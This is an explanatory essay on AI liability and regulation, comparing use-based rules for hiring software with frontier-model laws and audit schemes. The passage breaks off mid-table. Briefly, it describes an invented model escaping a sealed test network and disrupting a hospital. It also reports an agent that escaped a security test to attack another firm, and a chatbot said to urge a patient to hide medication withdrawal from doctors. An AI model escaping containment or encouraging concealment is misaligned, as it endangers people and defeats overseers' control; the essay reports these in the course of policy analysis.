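# Corporate responsibility for deployed algorithms and the governance of future general-purpose AI

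## Present harms, future AI and the terms of the debate

Companies use algorithms to rank job applicants, set prices, talk with people and choose what they see online. When one of these systems hurts somebody, a court or regulator may hold the company behind it responsible. Governments have also begun to write rules for the most capable AI models, mostly to address severe harms that have not happened yet. People who work on these two efforts disagree about how the efforts relate. Some think concern about future AI draws attention away from people whom software is hurting now. Others hope the law that protects those people can also apply to the companies that build the most powerful models.

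In one invented case, an accountant in her fifties applies for forty jobs. All forty employers rent the same screening software from one vendor, and her rejections arrive within minutes, some of them at night. No human has read her CV. She suspects that her age affected her score, but she cannot see the score.

In the other case, a company is testing its newest AI model on computer-security problems inside a sealed network. The model finds a way onto the internet, obtains stolen passwords and, while working on its test task, knocks out a hospital's booking system, causing patients to miss treatment. Nobody at the company told the model to interact with a hospital.

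The accountant may have a claim under discrimination law, if she can learn enough to bring it and can work out whether to sue the employers, the vendor or both. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American case, a rejected applicant sued the vendor. The patients may have a negligence claim against the company, but they would have to show what a careful company would have done, and the technology is so new that hardly any customary precautions exist.

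The vendor in the accountant's case is a *developer*, a company that builds a model or system. The employers are *deployers*, organisations that use a system on or for other people. The hospital case has a developer but no deployer, because nobody had yet put the model to use.

The software differs too. The screening tool is a *deployed algorithmic system*, meaning software in use now that scores, ranks, recommends, decides or converses. The escaped model is a *general-purpose AI model*, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into many products. It is also a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Lawmakers often identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them. All three terms can apply to the same software. For example, a chatbot that runs on a frontier model is also a deployed algorithmic system once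 the public starts using it.

*Algorithmic accountability* is the usual name for the duties and remedies that make an organisation answer for what its deployed systems do to people. *Frontier governance* covers the rules and practices meant to prevent severe harm from the most capable models, present and future.

### Before the harm and after it

Some rules apply before any harm occurs. A legislature can require a vendor to audit its screening software for bias, or forbid a company to train a model above a certain size without a licence. A company that skips the audit breaks the rule even if its software is fair. *Liability* applies after harm occurs. It is a legal duty to pay for, or otherwise put right, harm done to someone else. Its most common form is *negligence*, liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The difference matters to the accountant because damages go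 to her, while a fine for a missing audit normally goes to the state.

Negligence rules and regulation are both meant to make companies careful. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (2012) compared what they cost to enforce. In his example, a restaurant without sprinklers has a 4% long-run chance of a fire that does $100,000 of harm, and sprinklers reduce that chance to 1%. Sprinklers cost $2,000 and prevent $3,000 in expected harm, so installing them benefits society. An inspector can ensure that every restaurant has them by visiting each one at $500 a visit, which brings the total cost to $2,500 per restaurant.

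If there is no inspector but victims can sue, a restaurant without sprinklers faces an expected bill of $4,000 (4% of $100,000), so it pays $2,000 for sprinklers without being inspected. A court has to investigate only when there is a fire, which with sprinklers happens 1% of the time. If the investigation also costs $500, the expected cost of enforcement is $5.

That is a hundredfold saving, but it depends on assumptions that Shavell makes to isolate a single effect. In the model, every fire leads to a suit, the court never errs and the restaurant can always pay. If only some victims sue, the restaurant's expected bill is $4,000 multiplied by the share of fires that end in a lawsuit, and once that share drops below one half, going without sprinklers is cheaper. The accountant's case looks similar, because many people in her position will never find out that software turned them down, let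 alone why. A vendor that knows this has less reason to check its product.

The hospital case challenges a different assumption, that the developer can pay for the harm. The victims know that something happened to them, but a bad enough accident could cost more than the developer owns.

Shavell listed the considerations much earlier, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984): whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether it might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. A regulator who knows less than the company will tend to set the wrong precautions, which is a reason to prefer liability. Regulation is more attractive when injurers cannot pay or are unlikely to be sued. Because both kinds of problem are usually present, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984),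 his formal treatment of the choice, concludes that combining liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. He also thinks a company that has obeyed the regulations should still be open to a negligence suit, because a court can examine one accident in far more detail than an inspector can examine every business.

Whether a rule applies before or after harm is a separate question from whether it covers deployed algorithms or future general-purpose AI. Algorithmic accountability is therefore not limited to lawsuits, nor frontier governance to licences. A bias audit takes place before the harm, while a lawsuit by the hospital's patients would come after it.

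### How the camps formed

The division between people worried about present AI and those worried about future AI is much older than chatbots. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, calls the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". He traces the futurists to early researchers such as I. J. Good, who warned in 1965 that machines able to improve themselves would leave human intelligence far behind. The predictions of that period failed. During the quiet years that followed, known as the AI winter, most researchers turned to narrow systems that did one job, and many came to see talk of human-level machines as bad for the field's reputation.

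People concerned with present harms and people concerned with future AI had little reason to quarrel in public until the mid-2010s. Then deep learning began to produce systems that companies could sell, and at about the same time the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) persuaded a number of prominent people that a future AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, replied in the *New York Times* in 2016 that this hand-wringing was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", by which she meant discrimination above all. This is an early statement of the *distraction claim*, that attention to future AI risks takes attention away from present harms.

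Other critics of Bostrom had different reasons. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a problem too far off for anyone to work on usefully. Ng's point is about what research can achieve, and someone could accept it without caring about discrimination. Baum saw that the "presentist" side contained both sorts of people, and proposed dividing people instead into those who want AI developed for society's benefit and those who pursue it for its intellectual interest. That division would put Crawford and Bostrom on the same side.

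Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) also thought the split was a mistake, and argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that each side would benefit from reading the other. Policies and collaborations on privacy or bias set up now could shape how society handles much more powerful systems later, so anyone who cares about those systems should care how the early policies turn out. People who work on present problems could use the other side's practice in forecasting and contingency planning.

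In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It drew over 30,000 signatures, but also angry criticism from researchers on the social harms of AI, who thought it overlooked damage the industry was already doing. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) uses this exchange to show how poorly the usual terms describe the debate. "Near-term" harms such as discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future, while "long-term" problems of control might do serious damage within a decade. Calling only one group's work "safety" implies that a biased policing system is no danger to the people it targets.

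*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) maps co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and reports that 83.1% of collaborations stay within AI safety or within AI ethics. The division looks less sharp when measured by the keywords in people's papers, which the study used to assign them to fields. Of the 4,564 researchers in the network, all with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields.

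Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to classify about 3,500 papers by how each treated the other field. The model classified 95.4% as "disengagement", only 32 papers as attempts to discredit the other field, and 59 as attempts to join the two. The researchers' own labels agreed only modestly with the model's at first, and substantially after they had read the model's explanations and revised some of their labels. Most of the disengagement is probably due to specialisation, since a paper on the internal circuits of a neural network has no particular reason to discuss hiring. The figure is therefore good evidence that the two fields hold separate discussions, but rather weak evidence that they are hostile to each other.

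They also found that papers in both fields describe AI governance as inadequate, but ethics papers mainly treat governance as a way to assign liability and keep organisations accountable, while safety papers focus more on making systems technically reliable.

### Four questions under one label

The most useful repair to the vocabulary comes from Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. They collected definitions of the two terms and found that writers were switching between several different scales, sometimes within one definition. One guide to AI policy, for instance, defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four questions:

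- **Capabilities:** does the issue concern today's systems or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** do the effects fall now or far in the future?
- **Certainty:** how well do people understand the problem, and how speculative is it?
- **Extremity:** how large could the harm be?

Each of the four distinctions is a matter of degree. The first two are about time. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that the other two are closer to motives, since some people want to work on problems they can be sure of and others on the problems that could be worst. It is hard to do both at once, and Prunkl and Whittlestone think this tension may be what really divides the camps.

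People have argued past one another because they mixed up the scales. For example, Bostrom's argument never depended on superhuman AI arriving soon, but the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered him with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon.

Here is how three examples come out. Two of them involve the same screening software.

| Example | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
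|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening software unfairly rejects one applicant | In use now | Immediate | A familiar problem, though hard to prove in a single case | Serious for one person |
| Most employers rely on similar software for decades, and one group falls steadily behind | In use now | Decades away, perhaps irreversible | Uncertain | Very large |
| A frontier model escapes a test and attacks outside computers | The most advanced of its time | Immediate | Known to be possible; the worst case is uncertain | Anything from a nuisance to a catastrophe |

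The old labels obscure the issue in the middle row, the lasting effects of ordinary systems. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers were neglecting this sort of issue because it belonged to neither camp.

They concede that the four scales are not independent, since very extreme harms tend to be speculative. Two labels might therefore be enough for everyday use, but they are not enough for legal purposes. Negligence requires a harm that has already happened to an identifiable person, so the accountant can sue over the harm in the first row, but nobody can yet sue over the harm in the second. Extremity also matters because damages are worth only as much as the defendant can pay.

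The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* also describes a problem of timing, known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, nobody can predict what a technology will do, and by the time the effects are plain it is often too late to change them. Rules made in advance therefore have to be written before the effects are known, while liability often comes too late to change them. The essay suggests studying effects about five to fifteen years away, which are near enough to foresee and still open to change.

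### Where present harm and frontier AI meet

By the autumn of 2026, both kinds of worry appeared in the same lawsuits. In October, eight American states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, mainly under their consumer protection laws. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. They also accuse the company of creating rogue models that hacked into other firms. A documented incident supports the second accusation. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from a security test and targeted another AI company's systems, as Cameron (2026) reported in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT, and that its review of misaligned models has found nothing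 else close to the July incident.

The remedies sought, like the accusations, are mixed. NDTV's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Harms Children* reports that the states want damages, penalties and a court order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Such an order would impose something very like a licence condition on future models, in a case that began with past injuries.

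Private claimants have also brought dozens of suits, following earlier ones such as *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which concerned the death of a teenager who had used a chatbot. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a case in which the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer, allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her seizure medicine over about 25 days and urged her to keep the plan from her doctors. ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. Her parents' lawyers point to OpenAI's published rulebook for its models, which makes the ban on reproducing copyrighted text a firm rule that users cannot override but gives the guidance on medical advice lower authority. They argue that the company knew how to build the guardrail she needed. No court has yet ruled on these claims, and OpenAI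 notes that it has since withdrawn the model.

These cases raise largely different problems. A model need not be at the frontier to give bad medical advice, and a court could decide Wan's case without learning anything about how to contain an agent that breaks into computers. The cases are connected by their defendants, because the companies that build the most capable models also run products that hundreds of millions of people use. The law already has some remedies for injuries from those products.

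Two questions remain. Does work on algorithmic accountability take attention and political effort away from frontier governance, or vice versa? And how can the law hold developers liable for harm already done when there are often several contracts between them and the person harmed?

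## What each kind of rule requires of a company

A *use-based rule* applies to a company because of what people use a system for, such as hiring or lending, and it can cover both simple scoring formulas and large neural networks. A *capability-based rule* applies because of how powerful a model is, regardless of how anyone uses it. Use-based rules would cover the software that turned down the accountant, while capability-based rules could cover the model that attacked the hospital, even though nobody had yet put it to use.

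### Colorado's rule for automated decisions

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaces a broader 2024 act and applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. Its duties apply when software processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that influences a decision about someone's education, job, home, finances, insurance, health care or essential public services. The output only has to affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor in it, so software that decides which CVs a recruiter reads first would probably qualify.

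A tool that only summarises CVs for a human reader is exempt, as long as it produces no score or inference that influences the result. This exemption could prove generous, because leaving a candidate's best job out of a summary is a judgement about the candidate.

The developer is responsible to the deployer and must supply it with documentation on the system's intended uses, known harmful uses and limitations, the categories of data it learned from, and how a human should review its output. The deployer deals with the public. An employer, for example, must tell applicants beforehand that it uses such software, though a prominent link beside the application form is enough. If the decision goes against an applicant, the employer has 30 days to send a plain-language explanation of the decision and the software's part in it. The employer must also explain how to find out the software's name,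 version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data behind the result.

The applicant can then correct factual errors in that data and ask for a human to reconsider. Under the act, the reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the software, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply default to the score. But the employer owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so an employer with 20,000 applicants could argue that it need not review every case.

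The right to correction also has a limit, because the act exempts opinions, predictions and scores. If the software misreads the accountant's employment dates and infers that she has been out of work since 2019, she can have the dates corrected. But if it reads everything correctly and still gives her 31 out of 100, she has no right to have that score changed.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The maximum fine is $20,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). Colorado's consumer protection law counts violations separately for each consumer, so an employer that sent no explanations to 1,000 rejected applicants could in theory owe $20 million. But violations may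 go unnoticed. For the 2026–27 fiscal year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the act, assuming it needs an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee, or one person for two days a week.

The act creates no new private right of action, so an applicant cannot sue over a missing explanation. She can still sue under existing discrimination law, and the court then divides fault between developer and deployer according to how much each contributed. The developer is liable only for uses that it intended, marketed, contracted for or otherwise provided for.

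According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, the new act drops the 2024 version's explicit duty of care and mandatory impact assessments. An employer could therefore comply with the act while using a tool that is bad at choosing accountants, as long as it disclosed the tool's use.

### Europe's duties for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also regulates the design of the product. It lists certain uses as "high-risk", including software that screens or ranks job applicants. A developer can avoid the label by showing that its system does not materially influence decisions, unless the system profiles individuals, as most hiring screens do.

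Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must set up a process for finding and reducing its risks, examine the training data for bias, and write technical documentation, which it must keep for ten years. The system must log its operation, allow human oversight, and be appropriately accurate. For hiring software, the developer assesses its own product without outside inspection, declares that it meets these requirements, and registers it in an EU database.

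The employer must follow the developer's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the system. A rejected applicant whom the decision significantly affects can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. She can also complain to the national regulator. Companies that breach these duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but none of that money goes to the applicant. She also cannot rely on the high-risk duties yet, because EU institutions agreed in May 2026 to postpone them.

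### What the frontier laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous year. These thresholds come from a summary in the National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A developer can fall under the law even if its model has no customers and runs only in a sealed network.

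A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. California defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The company must also publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it. It must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the state.

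Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to tell an authority. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Among private individuals, only employees whom the company has punished for reporting dangers can sue under the act.

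Companies decide most of what goes into their own frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put SB 53 into practice, describes this as a response to an "evidence dilemma", which is essentially the Collingridge dilemma again. The state therefore lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and publish the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to check it. One awkward result is that a company that promises more in its framework has more promises it could break.

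The law's first big challenge came in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a security test and targeted another company. SB 53 did not cover the incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a break-in that steals data causes neither. The invented hospital case would probably have to be reported because patients missed treatment, but someone would first have to establish that the missed treatment injured them. Even then, the patients might not learn much from the report, because the California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law.

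Computing power is also a rough measure of danger. The California Legislature acknowledges in the findings of *SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows the same plan. As amended, it uses California's thresholds and requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred, a stricter deadline than California's. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise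 Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU sets two levels of duties for developers of general-purpose models. Every developer must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. There are exceptions for some openly released models. If training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

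| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (general-purpose models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Revenue threshold | $500 million, for the main duties | $500 million | None |
| Incident report | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
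| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The gap between the European and Californian penalties is larger than it looks. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum European fine is €300 million. Such a company could treat a single Californian fine as a minor expense, though it might care much more about the publicity.

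### Who owes what to a rejected applicant

This example applies both kinds of rule to a single job application. A vendor has built a CV-screening tool that sends each CV to a frontier developer's language model and turns the reply into a score. An employer rents the tool and rejects an accountant who lives in Denver. The table lists the duties in her case, and the equivalent duties if everything happened in the EU and the high-risk rules were in force.

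| Who owes the duty | To whom | American state law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Government | Safety framework, risk summaries and incident reports (SB 53) | Documentation on request; risk assessments and incident reports for the largest models |
| Frontier developer | Vendor | Usually nothing | Information on what the model can and cannot do |
| Vendor | Employer | Intended uses, limitations, training-data categories and review instructions (Colorado) | Instructions for a system that the vendor has tested and documented |
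| Employer | Applicant | Notice, an explanation within 30 days, correction of facts, and human review where commercially reasonable (Colorado) | Notice, and an explanation on request |
| Vendor or frontier developer | Applicant | Nothing under these acts | Nothing under this act |

The "usually nothing" in the second row depends on how Colorado's act defines a developer. The maker of a component is a developer if it designed, marketed or contracted for the component to go into decision software, but not if somebody built the component into such software without its actual knowledge. A frontier developer that sells general access to its model and never asks what customers do with it therefore has a good argument that it has no duties under the act. It would be a developer if it had advertised the model to recruitment firms, but the act describes documentation duties in terms of a complete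 decision system, so it is not obvious what the maker of one part has to hand over.

The Colorado act does help the accountant. If forty employers must each tell her that they used a scoring tool and, on request, who made it, she can learn that one vendor's product was behind all forty rejections. A lawyer can start a discrimination case from that kind of fact.

A job applicant has less recourse if the software is bad but does not discriminate. Suppose it marks her down because her CV is in two columns, and does the same to applicants of every age, sex and race. She can ask for an explanation and perhaps a human review, but the Colorado act does not require the employer to hold the job open in the meantime, and neither it nor the frontier laws give her damages. If the employer ignores its duties, she can complain to the attorney general, who may send a notice giving the employer 60 days to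 comply.

Suppose instead that the fault lies in the frontier model, which gives otherwise identical CVs lower marks when the graduation date is earlier. The frontier developer is best placed to fix this, since the same fault may affect every hiring product built on its model. SB 53 does not require the developer to look for it, because age bias in CV scoring falls far outside California's definition of catastrophic risk. Colorado's act may not cover the developer either. In Europe, the developer would have to document the model for the vendor, who would have to check the finished product for bias. In the United States, the accountant would have to rely on discrimination law and persuade a court that it applies to the frontier developer.

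### Records, incident reports and audits

Use-based and capability-based rules protect different people, but regulators enforce both largely by finding out what a company did, using much the same tools.

Records may be the most useful of these tools to someone who has been harmed. Software changes constantly, and by the time the accountant sees a lawyer, the vendor may have replaced the version that scored her. Colorado requires developers and deployers to keep records for at least three years to show that they complied, and developers' records must include version identifiers and logs of changes. The patients in the hospital case would need the same kind of evidence about the model, the network that was supposed to contain it, and who approved the test.

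Regulators use incident reports to learn of problems they would otherwise hear about from the news, if at all. Reporting is central to the frontier laws but less consistently required by use-based ones. The EU act requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. Serious incidents include breaches of the law protecting fundamental rights, so discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify. Colorado's 2024 act would have required companies to tell the attorney general about discrimination they discovered, but its replacement omits this requirement.

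An audit is an examination of a system by someone outside the team that built it. An auditor of hiring software might compare selection rates for men and women, while an auditor of a frontier model might test whether the model can escape its containment or check whether the company followed its own safety framework. These audits require very different skills, but both raise questions about who may call themselves an auditor, what auditors must disclose and who pays them.

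### California's two audit laws

In September 2026 California passed two laws about auditors. They apply to AI systems and models generally, so they could cover both a CV-screening tool and a frontier model.

AB 1405 sets minimum standards for AI audits. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor must give the client a signed report covering the scope and results of the audit, possible remedies for each deficiency, and whether the client followed its own safety protocols. The report must also list anything within the audit's scope that the auditor could not examine, which should make it harder to pass off a narrow audit as a thorough one.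 The auditor must keep the report and its supporting evidence for ten years, but the law does not require anyone to publish the report.

SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary grade of auditor, the *independent verification organisation*. The agency will award this status to auditors that can show expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing methods to measure them, and can revoke it for conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or poor security. The statute gives the agency until January 2028 to write the criteria, but Governor Gavin Newsom has since ordered it to finish them by May 1, 2027, and to complete key work on the auditor registry by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

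Neither law requires a company to have an audit. The main legal incentive to have one applies in lawsuits over harm from an AI system, where the fact that an audit took place under a standard the state has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" (enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). This provision covers harm from developing, modifying or using a system, so frontier developers, vendors and employers could all try to rely on it.

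An earlier draft, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given companies much more protection. If a developer's model held a certificate at the time of an injury, the developer would have had a *rebuttable presumption* of reasonable care. In the hospital case, the court would have presumed that the developer had been careful unless the patients proved otherwise. Patients suing for negligence normally have to prove carelessness anyway, but the certificate would also have given them an official finding to overcome. The enacted law lets the developer show the court its audit, and the court decides how much weight to give the audit.

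Lawyers are unsure how much protection that gives. According to an analysis on Mondaq, the exact meaning of the phrase is unclear, and courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt the company. If the auditor warned in March that the test network had a hole in it, and the model escaped through that hole in June, the patients' lawyers would want the March report, which AB 1405 requires the auditor to keep. A company that expects bad findings might therefore prefer not to commission an audit, and SB 813 allows this. SB 813 also rules out liability based solely on failure to meet one of its standards.

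In its comments on the California bill, BSA, a trade association for software companies, objected that lawmakers were building a system to regulate verifiers before deciding whether and where independent verification is necessary. It also warned that official methods could lock a young field into the wrong tests. That worry is reasonable for frontier models, since evaluators are still working out what to measure, but weaker for hiring, where people have been comparing selection rates for decades.

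### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and give candidates ten business days' notice. Fines run from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

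The auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's *impact ratio* is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law. The law covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so an audit could meet every requirement without testing for the age bias the accountant suspects.

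For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues sent student investigators to the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its score is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides a human's conclusion, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools fit that description. The researchers use the term "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that posts nothing is ignoring the rules or thinks its tool falls outside them.

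New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department relied largely on complaints and had received two in two years. When the department examined 32 companies, it found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools never reached the right department.

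A complaint-based system was bound to struggle because candidates who don't know about the software have no reason to complain about it. Colorado's requirement to write to each rejected applicant could help, and its definition of influence is much broader than New York City's. However, Colorado's enforcement budget suggests that its law may also be weakly enforced, as New York City's was.

### Who pays the auditor

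Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, defended California's audit laws by arguing that industry should not "grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Critics of such schemes answer that a company that chooses and pays its auditor is close to grading itself.

California's laws limit some of auditors' conflicts of interest. A verification organisation may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Auditors cannot review their own earlier work, and they cannot assign anyone to an audit who had a significant role in its subject matter at the client in the past 12 months. A draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit, but the final version's ban on seeking or accepting one applies only during the audit.

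Auditors still have an incentive to please the companies they examine, because they want to be hired again. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports this testimony and describes what the governor's expert panel proposed in November 2026. The panel wants compulsory audits of advanced models and licences for the auditors, and suggests that officials might assign the work so that companies no longer choose who examines them. It would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The legislature has not yet acted on these proposals. The panel considered only catastrophic risk, but its members argue that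 having trained, accredited auditors would also make it easier to test models for other harms.

Good evidence from another industry shows that assigning auditors works. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in which some factories instead received a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund. Other inspectors sometimes repeated these auditors' readings. Auditors chosen by the factories had systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories then polluted less.

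The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. Chimney emissions are also much easier to remeasure than a frontier model's behavior. A second inspector can put a probe in the same smoke, but two competent teams testing whether a model will try to escape may use different methods and honestly reach different answers. Audits of hiring software are easier to repeat than these model tests, because a second auditor with the same records can recalculate the selection rates.

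## Does concern about future AI reduce concern about present harms?

New York City's experience suggests that rules about hiring software achieve little unless somebody has the time and money to enforce them. The worry behind the distraction claim is that fear of future AI could draw attention, money or skilled people away from this kind of work, leaving people like the accountant worse off. People argued about this for years with hardly any data, but researchers have now measured parts of it.

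### The claim and the people who make it

Soon after the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who had helped document bias in face-analysis software, replied with three co-authors. Writing for DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded, they warned against letting "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" distract people from what companies were already doing: exploiting workers, taking data, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products put out. Their description of powerful digital minds as "imaginary" has become harder to defend since the OpenAI agent's escape in July 2026. Their claim about distraction does not depend on that word, though, because a real danger can still take up too much attention.

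Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further in a paper summarised on DAIR's page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism, which holds that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate decisions today. They trace the drive to build human-level AI to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that the people behind this drive use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

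*The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, objects to how longtermists weigh the future against the present. Governments normally give future harms and benefits less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a harm a century away counts for about a twentieth of the same harm today. According to CEPS, longtermists set the rate at zero, so the huge number of people who might live in the future outweighs everyone alive now.

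This objection is weaker against people who expect disaster soon. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) calls the extinction thesis an "ideological distraction" from the concentration of computing power in a few companies. But it describes the two warnings it criticizes, both widely read and from 2025, as predicting catastrophe within a decade. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a harm ten years away counts for about three-quarters as much as the same harm today, so anyone who believes those forecasts has reason to worry even if they give no weight to future generations. The CEPS commentary's main example also fits poorly with its title, because the commentary ends by welcoming the fact that EU lawmakers ignored the alarm and agreed on rules for systems in use today.

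The strongest argument that concern about future AI reduces concern about present harms comes from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that long-term risks matter and that work on present and future harms could in theory help each other. They object to setting priorities by multiplying the probability of an outcome by the number of lives at stake. Suppose a project would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million, and a trillion people would live in the future if humanity survived. By this method, the project is worth a million lives and outranks a reform that would spare 100,000 job applicants an unfair rejection. Yet nobody can check the one-in-a-million figure, and the calculation leaves out the applicants' rights. Anyone who reasons this way will put the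 future first almost every time, which is why Loi and colleagues write that "one framework is designed to override the other".

That is a good argument against people who make this calculation. How much it matters depends on whether those people control budgets and laws, and lawmakers can worry about catastrophe without making the calculation themselves. California's threshold for catastrophic risk is about the scale of a bad industrial accident, which a legislator can want to prevent without having a theory about the distant future.

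Legislation aside, concern about future AI could displace concern about present harms in at least four ways, each of which needs separate evidence.

| Channel | What would support the claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
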